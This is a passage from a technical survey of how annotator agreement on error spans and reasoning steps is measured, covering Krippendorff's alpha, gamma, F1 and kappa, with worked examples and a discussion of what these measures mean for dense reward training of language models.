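For chance, Krippendorff imagines sliding one span past another. Averaged over every position in which they overlap and one in which they only touch, two same-type spans of lengths *a* and *b* have a difference of (*a*² + *b*²) / (*a* + *b*). For lengths 4 and 6, this is 5.2. Expected disagreement combines all pairs of spans, regardless of who drew them:

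$$D_e = \frac{\sum (a^2 + b^2 + ab\,d^2)}{\sum (a+b)}$$

The spans in the example have lengths 5, 8 and 2. The three pairs give (89 + 29 + 68) / (13 + 7 + 10) = 6.2, so the span-based alpha is 1 − 5.5 / 6.2 = 0.11.

The length-based version, *uα*, compares stretches of text and treats "unmarked" as one more label. With a single error type and two annotators, it is

$$_u\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2MG}{(M+G)^2 - \sum L^2 - G}$$

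*D_o* is the share of the text on which the annotators differ, *M* and *G* are the total marked and unmarked lengths across both annotators, and *L* is the length of an individual span. A and B differ on 9 of 20 words, so *D_o* is 0.45. Together they have 15 marked and 25 unmarked words, and the squared span lengths add up to 25 + 64 + 4 = 93. Expected disagreement is therefore 750 / (1,600 − 93 − 25), or 0.506, and alpha is again 0.11.

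Subtracting the squares removes comparisons between words of the same span from the formula's estimate of chance. Ordinary alpha calculated on single words excludes only each word's comparison with itself, and gives 0.06 for the same marks. The two formulas are identical if every unit is one word long, as Mathet (2016) notes in *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, the manual for a free program that calculates these coefficients.

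Two further coefficients isolate parts of the length-based one. The first (*|uα*) measures agreement only on whether text is marked or unmarked, which is all there is to measure when there is a single type. The second (*cuα*) covers only text that both annotators marked, and measures whether they gave it the same type. In Krippendorff's example, two observers draw nine spans with five categories. The span-based alpha is 0.49, the length-based alpha is 0.34, and *cuα* is 0.46, or 0.74 if the categories are points on a numerical scale. Klie and colleagues recommend *cuα* to researchers who want to ignore gaps and take labels into account. Like alpha on first-error positions alone, it ignores errors that only one annotator noticed, so it is a poor main measure of agreement for dense rewards.

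The program does not accept overlapping spans from the same annotator, so it cannot handle data in which one phrase is marked as both false and irrelevant. Researchers can get around this by treating each type of span as a separate task. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) does this for passages such as background facts and conclusions, counting characters inside spans of the given type as marked and all others as unmarked.

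Li, Yuan and colleagues object to how these coefficients estimate chance agreement. Krippendorff's 1995 version shifted the annotations around the text, a method they consider poorly justified and sensitive to where the spans lie. Later versions pool spans from all texts, so an answer with many errors and an answer with one get the same estimate. Li, Yuan and colleagues also argue that when errors are rare, disagreement about irrelevant text can dominate alpha.

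The pooling objection is sound, and the same problem arises when first-error positions from long and short solutions are pooled. The example gives less support to the last objection. In the 200-word text, the length-based alpha is 0.38, close to the token F1 of 0.40, which ignores text that neither annotator marked. The span-based alpha has a different fault. Its formula uses only the spans, so it stays at 0.11 however long the text is. An overlap between two annotators therefore gets the same credit in a 2,000-word answer as in a 20-word one, although it is far less likely to be accidental in the longer answer.

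### Gamma

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015) took another approach with their gamma measure, which first matches A's spans to B's. James describes it as combining segmentation and categorisation, since differences in boundaries and labels both lower the score.

Gamma starts from a cost for pairing two spans *u* and *v*:

$$d(u,v) = \left(\frac{|s_u - s_v| + |e_u - e_v|}{\ell_u + \ell_v}\right)^2 + d_{\text{type}}(u,v)$$

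The letters *s*, *e* and *ℓ* stand for a span's start, end and length. The second term is 0 for the same type and, in the simplest setting, 1 for a different one. Leaving a span without a partner costs 1. Dividing by length makes a two-word shift expensive for a short span and cheap for a long one, and squaring makes small shifts cheaper still. The calculation then has four steps:

1. List the possible alignments, in which each span has at most one partner from the other annotator.
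2. Add up the costs of the pairs and the unpaired spans in each alignment, and divide by the average number of spans per annotator. The result is the alignment's disorder.
3. Keep the alignment with the lowest disorder, *δ_o*.
4. Do the same for many random sets of annotations, and average their lowest disorders to get *δ_e*. Gamma is 1 − *δ_o* / *δ_e*.

In the example, A's span and B's first span start two words apart and end five words apart, and their lengths add up to 13. The penalty for pairing them is (7/13)² = 0.29, and the penalty for leaving B's second span unpaired is 1. With an average of 1.5 spans per annotator, the disorder is 1.29 / 1.5 = 0.86. Pairing A's span with B's second span would carry a penalty of 9, so pairing it with the first is clearly better. With several annotators, each group in the alignment contains at most one span from each annotator, and its penalty is the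 average over all pairs of annotators.

To build the random sets, Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier take an annotator's real marks, cut the text at a random point and swap the two parts. This preserves the number of spans and their typical lengths and spacing. One 20-word answer is too short to resample this way, but a simpler version can easily be checked by hand. If we slide A's span through all 16 positions it could occupy and leave B's spans in place, the average disorder is 0.90. Gamma is then 1 − 0.86 / 0.90, or about 0.05. In the 200-word text, the average rises to 1.89 and gamma to 0.55.

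*LLMs as Span Annotators* notes that gamma is undefined when either annotator marked nothing, so such texts drop out of the calculation. These texts matter in error annotation because they include cases where one person found a fault and the other found none. The researchers therefore add a separate score for them, which is 1 if neither annotator marked anything and is lower the more the other marked. F1 has a milder version of the problem, which goes away if researchers add up the matches and marks over all answers before dividing, instead of averaging a score per answer.

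The table collects the results for A and B.

| Measure | 20-word text | Same marks in a 200-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Soft F1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Token kappa | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Length-based alpha | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Span-based alpha | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gamma, with the simpler estimate of chance | 0.05 | 0.55 |

### Which disagreements lower which measure

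Real annotators shift boundaries, miss errors, split one error into two and choose different types, often in the same answer. To separate these effects, suppose that A marks words 11 to 20 and 61 to 70 of a 100-word answer made up of five 20-word sentences. B always marks words 61 to 70 exactly as A does, but treats the first error in one of four ways:

- *Shifted:* B marks words 8 to 17.
- *Missed:* B marks nothing there.
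- *Split:* B marks words 11 to 15 and words 16 to 20 as two errors.
- *Different type:* B marks the same words but chooses another error type.

| Measure | Shifted | Missed | Split | Different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Overlap F1, one partner per span | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Token F1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Length-based alpha | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
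| Span-based alpha | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Disorder in gamma (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.045 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Sentences with the same label | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The F1 scores in the table require matching types. Without this requirement, all three would score 1.00 in the last column, so researchers who report a span F1 should state whether types had to match.

When two annotators mark the same error but one span is shifted by three words, exact-match F1 penalizes them more than if one had missed the error. The shift leaves two unmatched spans, one from each annotator, while the omission leaves only one. For a reward model, the omission is usually more harmful because it teaches the model to treat faulty text as correct. Exact-match F1 is therefore a poor measure of agreement unless the boundaries themselves are the target.

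When one annotator marks a passage as a single span and another splits it into two adjacent spans, token F1 and the length-based alpha do not count this as disagreement, because the same words are marked either way. Krippendorff acknowledges that the length-based coefficients do not capture where one span ends and the next begins, and that the span-based coefficient exists partly to preserve that information.

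The span-based alpha is zero for a missed span because it counts a lone span at twice its length. When all spans are equally long and the annotators otherwise agree perfectly, alpha equals 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the proportion of lone spans among all pairs and lone spans. It is unsuitable for sparse errors because it reaches zero when *p* is one half, even in a long text where annotators would be very unlikely to mark the same ten words by chance.

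No measure in the table handles repeated text well. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* points out that two annotators who both want to mark the word "trip" may have several occurrences to choose from. Similarly, if an answer gives a false revenue figure twice and each annotator highlights a different occurrence, they have found the same error, but every position-based measure treats their marks as unrelated. Instructing annotators to mark every occurrence, or only the first, prevents this.

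Comparing two measures on the same data can show what kind of disagreement is present. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* reports a unitizing alpha and soft F1 for the original spans and for the same spans converted to sentences. The alphas barely changed, but soft F1 rose for three of the passage types. The researchers take this increase as evidence that some of the disagreement was about span boundaries rather than labels.

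### Matching the measure to the reward

The right measure of agreement depends on how the training procedure uses the spans. Any disagreement that changes the rewards matters, even if the annotators would consider it trivial; other disagreements do no harm. The safest method is to convert both annotators' spans to rewards with the same code and compare the results.

| The reward applies to | What two annotators need to agree on | Suitable measure | A and B in the 20-word text |
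|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | Which words are wrong | Token F1 with a length-based alpha | 0.40 and 0.11 |
| Each sentence | Whether the sentence contains an error | Kappa on sentence labels | Agree on one of two sentences |
| Each error, with a fixed penalty | How many errors there are, and roughly where | Gamma, or overlap F1 with one partner per span | 0.05 and 0.67 |
| The whole output | Whether there is any error | Kappa on whole outputs | Agree |

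When every marked token receives a penalty, as in the BALTO study, a reward learned from A's labels would differ from one learned from B's on 9 of the 20 words. Splitting one span into two does not change the penalties, so it does not matter here that token-level measures cannot detect the split.

Now suppose that words 1 to 16 form one sentence and words 17 to 20 another. Suppose also that a sentence counts as faulty if an annotator marks any part of it, which is the rule Wu and colleagues used for factual errors. Both annotators then label the first sentence faulty, so their five-word difference over where the error ends no longer matters. They disagree on the second, where only B marked anything. Two sentences are too few for a meaningful kappa, but over a few hundred answers it measures the agreement that this reward depends on.

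Smaller segments preserve more of the disagreement. If there were a comma after word 9 and segments ended at commas, the output would have three segments: words 1 to 9, 10 to 16 and 17 to 20. B's first span touches two of them and A's span touches one, so the annotators would agree on one segment out of three instead of one out of two. If the whole output is one segment, A and B agree completely, but the label no longer shows where the error is. Denser rewards therefore need more precise agreement between annotators. Before deciding how dense to make the reward, researchers can look for the smallest segment at which agreement is still acceptable.

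When the reward applies a fixed penalty per error, whatever its length, aligned spans are the natural thing to compare. Splitting one error into two doubles the penalty, while moving a boundary by a word or two hardly matters. Gamma treats splits and small boundary shifts in roughly the same way. If the reward depends only on the number of errors in the output, ordinary alpha on the counts is enough, and when A marks one error and B marks two, they differ by 1.

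None of these figures has an accepted pass mark. James notes that F1, gamma and other measures for spans and segments have no standard scale, because the scores depend on how finely people annotate and how much credit the measure gives partial matches. A gamma of 0.6 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.6. It makes more sense to compare two groups of annotators, or two versions of the instructions, on the same texts with the same measure.

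### Words in a span are not separate judgements

Token-level measures count a few decisions as many data points. When B highlighted words 7 to 14, B made one judgement and placed two boundaries, but the token-level table records eight marks. The unmarked words aren't independent either, because a reader who accepts a sentence accepts all its words together.

Treating each word as an independent decision hardly affects the agreement score but makes it look far more precise than it is. Fifty answers of 200 words give 10,000 word-by-word comparisons between two annotators. If each annotator in effect made one decision per 20-word sentence, there are only 500 independent comparisons, and the confidence interval should be √20, or about 4.5, times as wide as the usual formula gives. Subtracting the squared span lengths in the length-based alpha does not fix this, because it adjusts the estimate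 of chance agreement, not the sample size.

The bootstrap described earlier for steps fixes this problem if it resamples whole answers, keeping all annotators' marks in each answer together. It also helps to report the number of answers and spans alongside the result, since 10,000 tokens may contain only 40 highlighted errors.

Token counts also give long spans extra weight. One disagreement over a 50-word passage counts as much as ten disagreements over five-word phrases, so an annotator who likes to highlight whole sentences can dominate the score. This weighting is appropriate when the reward is assigned per token, but otherwise it is a reason to report a span-level or sentence-level figure as well.

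Even a correct interval assumes that the annotators worked independently. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, annotators started from spans that software had proposed, and the paper says this probably contributed to their consistent boundaries. Two people who leave the same suggestion untouched agree perfectly on its boundaries, even if neither would have drawn them there.

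## Where annotators disagree about spans

Annotators who mark the same text independently can disagree about whether there is an error, where it begins and ends, what type it is, and whether a feature they both noticed counts as a fault. Almost every study that measured agreement on exact spans found it to be poor. These causes contribute in different proportions and do not all affect a reward in the same way.

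### From spans to segments

Wu and colleagues had two workers mark errors in each of 300 answers. The exact boundaries of the marked spans rarely matched, but agreement was much higher on the units used for rewards. Workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent content in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether a whole answer was missing information in 85%.

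The paper does not report kappa, but the proportions in its training data allow an estimate:

| Error type | Unit | Raw agreement | Units with an error | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 7,379 of 15,438 (48%) | 0.66 |
| Factual | Sentence | 92% | 1,600 of 5,011 (32%) | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

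For factual errors, chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68², or about 0.565, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.82. Missing information has slightly higher raw agreement than irrelevance but a lower kappa. Most answers were incomplete, so workers would often have agreed by chance.

These estimates assume that the 300 answers had the same proportions of errors as the training data, which may not be true. The researchers counted irrelevant sub-sentences after removing short spans, so the workers' original marks covered more of them. This hardly affects the estimate, since kappa would still be 0.65 if 60% of sub-sentences had an error. The factual count is less reliable. Workers did not check irrelevant text for accuracy, so the count leaves out sentences whose only error was irrelevance. If the 92% agreement figure includes those sentences, and there were as many of them as of the sentences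 counted, only 16% of sentences had a factual error and kappa falls to 0.70.

The researchers removed irrelevance-type spans under five words partly because of disagreement, since they attributed many of these spans to unusually strict workers. A sub-sentence that lost its only span then counted as error-free, which matched the lenient worker's judgment. But length is a crude test of strictness, because the instructions told workers to keep spans as short as possible. If one worker highlights four words and another highlights the same four plus a fifth, the rule deletes the first span and keeps the second, so a trivial boundary difference produces opposite labels. The rule did not apply to factual errors, where a wrong name or year may be only one or two words long.

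The researchers chose the 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task, and sent them feedback throughout. Less carefully chosen workers would probably agree with each other less.

### Disagreement about boundaries

Annotators can agree that an answer contains invented content and disagree only about its boundaries. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three people mark each answer in SHEEP, a dataset of errors in text about images. In one answer, a model says in French that a black sheep is grazing, and that its lowered head shows this. All three annotators marked invented content, but one highlighted four phrases, another two longer passages, and the third the whole answer.

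No two of these spans have the same start and end, so exact-match F1 is 0 for every pair of annotators. Character F1 is between 0.70 and 0.80. All three marked something in both sentences, so their sentence labels agree completely. But with a fixed penalty per character, the third annotator's marks would result in almost twice the total penalty of the first's.

Translation research has larger samples, and its annotators usually follow one of two schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error and give it a category and a severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA) omits the category. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares people's marks on translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the news portion of the 2023 WMT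 data.

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports a comparison from a competition in detecting spans of hallucination, meaning content a model has made up. One competing team marked the English validation set itself and compared its spans with the official ones using intersection over union (IoU), the length both sides marked divided by the length either marked.

| Text | Annotators compared | Measure | Agreement |
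|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 translations, two language pairs, MQM (Almaghout and colleagues) | Three independent annotation rounds | Overlap F1; character F1 | 0.51; 0.43 |
| 2025 translations, 14 language pairs, ESA (Almaghout and colleagues) | Independent annotation rounds | Overlap F1; character F1 | 0.45; 0.43 |
| 2023 news translations, two language pairs, MQM (Riley and colleagues) | Professional translators, three per segment | Character F1, with half credit if severities differ | 0.31–0.35 |
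| Model answers in English (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*) | Team members against the official labels | IoU | 0.43 on average; 0.37–0.48 by annotator |

The two character F1 scores for the 2023 translations use different definitions, so the gap between them does not show that the news translations were harder to annotate. An IoU of 0.43 on a single answer is equivalent to an F1 of 0.60. Disagreement about boundaries is not the only reason for that result, because the team did not have the exact reference texts used for the official labels and suspected that its guidelines also differed. Its best automatic system reached 0.57, higher than any of its human annotators. The system may have matched the official labelling conventions better without being better at finding false statements.

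In the translation data, annotators disagree mainly about which parts of the text to mark, not about exactly where a span starts and ends. Overlap F1 ignores almost every boundary difference, and it is still only about 0.5, so roughly half of the spans that one annotator marked did not overlap with any span that another had marked.

### Omission or rejection

When only one of two annotators marks a span, the other may have overlooked the problem or not bothered to mark it, which is an omission. The other annotator may also have considered the passage and found it acceptable, which is active disagreement.

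*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) argues that omission explains much of the disagreement in its data. Four annotators read pairs of long responses, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked and 0.5 liked passages per response. On 100 items that all four annotators completed, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for the choice between responses. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was "negligible", and the paper gives no figure for it.

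The researchers point out that nobody asked the annotators to mark every good or bad feature. Annotators had no set number of spans to mark and were told to imagine pointing out to someone else what they had liked or disliked. An annotator working this way may leave out many marks they would accept as reasonable if asked. Others may make nearly the same criticism with slightly different boundaries or reasons. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences rather than noise.

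The argument is plausible, because two annotators who see the same problems can have low overlap if each marks only some of them. Suppose a response has 15 weak passages, and two annotators would object to all of them but each marks five at random. They will share 1.7 marks on average, for an F1 of 0.33. But two annotators who rejected each other's unmatched marks could get the same score, so we can't tell from overlap alone which explanation is right.

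Researchers could test this directly by showing annotators each other's unmatched spans, without saying who marked them, and asking whether each criticism is fair. They should also include some of each annotator's own spans, to measure consistency, and some random spans, to measure how readily annotators approve whatever they see. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

Riley and colleagues ran a similar experiment on translation errors. Professional translators first marked errors from scratch. They then received a set of existing marks, without being told where these came from, and could keep, change, delete or add to them. In a separate check, the researchers planted false error marks on random stretches of one or two tokens that no translator had marked. The ranges below cover the two language pairs.

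| Marks shown | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| Another translator's | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| Planted errors | 13–25% | 4–5% | 71–82% | Not applicable |

Translators accepted 75–79% of a colleague's marks, with or without changes. The overlap F1 of 0.51 suggests that they had already found about 51 of every 100 marked errors themselves. If they accepted all of those marks, they also accepted 24 to 28 of the other 49 and deleted 21 to 25. By this rough estimate, about half of the unmatched marks were omissions and half were active disagreements. The share of omissions may be somewhat lower, because translators also let 18–29% of the planted errors stand in some form.

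The translators' second pass is clearer evidence that annotators miss errors, because each translator was reviewing their own marks, not someone else's. They deleted about a tenth of their marks and added 30 to 41 new ones for every 100 they had originally made. The first pass therefore caught about 70–75% of the errors the same person eventually marked. If two translators had identical standards and each missed a different, random 25–30% of the errors, their F1 would be between 0.70 and 0.75 even with perfect boundaries.

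Most of the disagreement remained after a second annotation pass. Character F1 between separate groups of translators rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 when both sets of annotations had gone through that pass.

For translation errors, CH-Wang and colleagues would be about half right, but the proportion could be quite different for likes and dislikes. Even if every unmatched span were an omission, omissions could still damage a reward, depending on how the training method treats unmarked text. Wu and colleagues normally use an unmarked segment as an example of error-free text, so an omission becomes a false label. CH-Wang and colleagues instead have a model rewrite only the disliked passages and then train on the difference between the versions, so an omission mostly means a missed opportunity to improve the response.

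### Approving a span and finding one

Some studies report much higher agreement because they showed people the suspected error. This is an easier task, and it measures something else.

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that writes a critique of a response and lists its good and poor spans. Three annotators checked 100 examples from each of three datasets, judging whether the model had identified the spans correctly and whether the critique justified them. The reported accuracy was 94% for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. The paper does not report how often the three annotators agreed.

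These figures measure whether people accept a model's marks. They show little about errors the model failed to mark, since nobody independently searched the responses for errors. On the open-ended questions, the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o, which supplied its training labels, had marked as negative. A model that marks one obvious error and misses four others could still get full approval for its span, but a dense reward based on its marks would not penalize the four it missed.

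Showing annotators where to look also raises their agreement. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language compared an original sentence with an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination and, if so, what type. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) used the same design and reports an average kappa of 0.83. Because the comparison showed where the error was, these annotators could not disagree about boundaries and were unlikely to overlook anything. Their agreement is good evidence that people can classify an error they are shown, but not that they would find the same errors in an ordinary answer.

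Suggestions can help annotators find real errors, but they can also lead them to accept false ones. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which translation annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. Riley and colleagues used planted errors in their study, which help to separate the two effects. The median translator kept only 9–14% of the planted errors unchanged, but one kept 79%. Without planted errors, that translator's acceptance of false suggestions would have looked like agreement. Any project that reports agreement on pre-marked text should include planted errors.

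### Disagreement about type and severity

Annotators who mark the same passage may still assign the error to different categories. In the 2023 translations, overlap F1 was 0.51 when categories did not have to match. When categories had to match, the highest score for any category was 0.37, for mistranslation. The combined score is roughly a weighted average of the category scores, so it cannot be much above 0.37. This means more than a quarter of the overlapping marks must have had different categories.

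Requiring severities to match similarly lowers agreement. In the 2025 data, it reduced overlap F1 from 0.45 to 0.32 for major errors and 0.23 for minor ones. These drops imply that annotators gave different severities to at least 29% of the overlapping marks. The standard MQM formula weights a major error at 5 and a minor error at 1, so a reward with those weights would penalise the same phrase five times as heavily if one annotator marked it major and the other minor.

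Some categories are defined in ways that make them hard to tell apart. Mickus and colleagues distinguish invention, which is content absent from the image, from mischaracterisation, which is a wrong description of something present. When they compared the annotators' labels with those of a model and of people who had written false answers on purpose, these two types were often confused. For example, an answer that says a sheep is grazing when it is standing still could be labelled as inventing an activity or as mischaracterising the sheep.

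An order of priority between error types can settle such cases, but it can also make disagreement about one type look like disagreement about another. In the study by Wu and colleagues, irrelevance took priority over falsehood. If one worker thinks a phrase is relevant and marks it as false, while another marks it as irrelevant, their labels can conflict on both types even though both workers think the phrase is bad. Part of the measured disagreement about facts may therefore be disagreement about relevance. Wu and colleagues avoided some further conflicts by merging the five types workers could choose for a span into two.

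Researchers can see how much of the disagreement is about error types by calculating agreement twice on the same marks, with and without the types. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) calculates token-level kappa once for six types of hallucination and once for hallucinated text of any type. Only the second figure matters if the reward penalizes every type equally.

### Disagreement about taste

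Annotators may also notice the same feature but disagree about whether it is a fault. "Awkward" was the second most common category in the 2023 translations, yet its F1 was only 0.19, compared with 0.36 for omitted content, which was rarer. An annotator can check for missing content against the source text, whereas awkwardness depends more on the reader's judgment. The estimates for Wu and colleagues show a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.82 for factual errors and 0.66 for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

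Annotators can disagree about whether a segment contains any errors at all. In the 2023 data, F1 for identifying error-free segments was 0.10, so when one annotator found no errors in a segment, another usually found at least one. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long segments and to disagreement over whether slight imperfections count as minor errors.

Annotators can agree closely when the rules are clear. In the 2025 data, Krippendorff's alpha on the annotators' overall scores was above 0.90 for translations into Egyptian Arabic, but below 0.667 for nearly all other language pairs. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions said to give zero to a translation in the wrong language. The high agreement shows that annotators could recognise the wrong variety of Arabic, but not that they would agree about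 errors in a translation into the right one.

Taste also helps to explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Wu and colleagues found better agreement on their fine-grained labels than on choices between whole responses, while CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on choices and almost none on spans. Wu and colleagues asked annotators for every error of a few defined types and measured agreement on whole segments. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for likes and dislikes and measured agreement on exact spans. Their list of reasons for disliking a passage includes factual mistakes, wordiness, an unsuitable tone and disagreeing with it. Treating variation as information makes sense for complaints about tone, because readers' preferences differ, but makes little sense for a false date. Researchers who collect both kinds of complaint should therefore calculate agreement on them separately.

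### Do finer units help?

In the study by Wu and colleagues, agreement rose when the units changed from free spans to sentences, which are coarser. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement rose with finer units when people judged whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. In the coarse version, three people each rated the whole summary. In the fine version, three people judged every clause as faithful or not, and a summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. With the finer units, the average standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 across all three test conditions.

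The two findings are compatible because both support asking annotators yes-or-no questions about short units of text that someone else has already separated. Krishna and colleagues split the sentences at punctuation and conjunctions before annotation began, so their annotators did not choose where units started or ended.

However, summary scores can have a smaller spread even when annotators reject different clauses. Suppose that a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator has a 10% chance of rejecting each one, independently. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 6.7 points, very close to the result for the stories, although they would agree on individual clauses only by chance. Averaging many judgements cancels much of the disagreement. This helps in scoring a whole summary but not in a dense reward, which depends on each judgement separately. Also, the coarse ratings for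 the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence on single clauses. The researchers altered 50 clauses of human-written summaries, for example by changing a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged 92–93% of the clauses correctly, and Fleiss' kappa was between 0.63 and 0.71. Kappa was highest when annotators had no automatic hints about which parts of the source to check.

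Those values are probably too high for ordinary model output. Mickus and colleagues had the same group of annotators mark errors people had written deliberately and errors in randomly chosen model answers. Agreement was highest on deliberate errors and lowest on random answers, which are closer to what a reward model has to score.

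## Where annotators disagree about reasoning steps

When a solution is already divided into steps, annotators only have to judge whether each step is correct. Even so, people with doctoral training in mathematics who are given a reference solution often disagree about which step is the first wrong one. Sometimes one annotator has made a mistake. In other cases both choices are defensible, because the instructions don't specify exactly what counts as a wrong step.

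Suppose that two numbers add up to 10, and a problem asks for twice their largest possible product. The answer is 50. A model writes:

1. Call the numbers x and 10 − x.
2. By symmetry, their product is largest when both are 5.
3. Note that 10 is an even number.
4. The largest product is 5 × 5 = 20.
5. Twice that is 2 × 20 = 40.

Step 4 is plainly wrong. Step 2 is true, but symmetry doesn't prove it. The same argument would show that the sum of the squares is largest when both numbers are 5, but it is smallest there. Step 3 is true but useless, and step 5 correctly doubles a wrong number.

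### Where a step ends

If a single model writes all the solutions, researchers can control the line breaks, as Lightman and colleagues did. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had a model generate one step at a time and stop at the end of each line.

Different models divide their solutions into steps differently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions to mathematics problems from twelve models for *ProcessBench*. Some models broke their text into short fragments that made no sense alone, and others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and told a language model to insert new ones without changing the words. The language model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026)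 used the same method for solutions to science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*.

How a solution is divided into steps affects how often annotators agree. In one ProcessBench solution, a single step states the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and uses it to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Everyone who notices the mistake marks that step. If the identity and its use were in separate steps, an annotator who skimmed the identity and caught only the wrong result would mark the later step. Longer steps make agreement easier but labels less precise, as does labeling whole sentences instead of freely drawn spans. An agreement figure therefore applies only to solutions divided in the same way.

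A line break can even lead an annotator to mark an error. Uesato and colleagues print a solution that they considered correct but that an annotator had marked as faulty because of a blank step before the final answer.

### Unproved steps and useless steps

Three sets of instructions treat the example differently.

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
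| 2: true but unproved | Correct | Positive, neutral or negative, depending on the reading | Correct, or the first error if the missing proof matters |
| 3: true but useless | Correct | Neutral | Correct |
| 4: wrong | First error | Negative | First error, if step 2 passed |
| 5: follows from step 4 | Incorrect by rule | No label | No label |

Step 2 isn't a major mistake as Uesato and colleagues define one, because it is true and the writer wouldn't have to undo it. Zheng and colleagues also count "completeness errors", which include missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. A strict annotator would decide that the missing proof affects validity and mark step 2, while a lenient one would accept step 2 because its claim is true and mark step 4.

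In PRM800K, the label for a true claim that is hard to check depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of the labels is used. In the appendix, even a neutral step must be easy to verify, so such a claim would count as negative.

Two mathematicians who agree on every fact about this solution can therefore mark different first errors, one at step 2 and the other at step 4. Both think step 4 is wrong, but the one who stopped at step 2 never labelled step 4. If they had labelled all five steps, they would have disagreed only about step 2.

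Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps like step 3. Their decision made little difference to choosing among finished solutions. When they scored each solution by the product of its step scores, their reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems if neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% if they counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%.

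How neutral steps are scored could matter more for a dense reward, because each step's score affects training directly. If neutral steps earn a full reward, the reward does not discourage harmless filler. Lightman and colleagues had a related problem early in data collection. Labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress.

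### Stopping at the first error

Most projects ask annotators only for the first error, which avoids the debatable question of whether later steps that rely on it are correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra perfectly while using the wrong value. Sun and colleagues and Tyen and colleagues stop at the first error for the same reason.

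Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first error. One was to make the comparison with whole-solution labels fair. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first error. The other was to keep the labelling effort similar, because without an answer to check against, annotators already have to look for the first error to decide whether a solution is correct.

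Stopping at the first error leaves out what happens afterwards. In another solution from Uesato and colleagues, a baker aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracts, getting 120 − 55 = 65. It then treats 65 as the number of crates sold and concludes that the baker missed the target by 120 − 65 = 55. The two mistakes cancel out, and every statement in the last step is true. A rule that marks everything from the first error onward as incorrect still gives that step a negative label.

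In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) label every step in solutions to questions about sound recordings. They mark a step after a mistake as incorrect only if it makes a new mistake, takes the old one as fact or actively reinforces it. For example, if a model mistook a barking dog for a car horn, the later step "The horn places the scene on a street" would be incorrect, but an accurate remark about the speaker's voice would still be correct.

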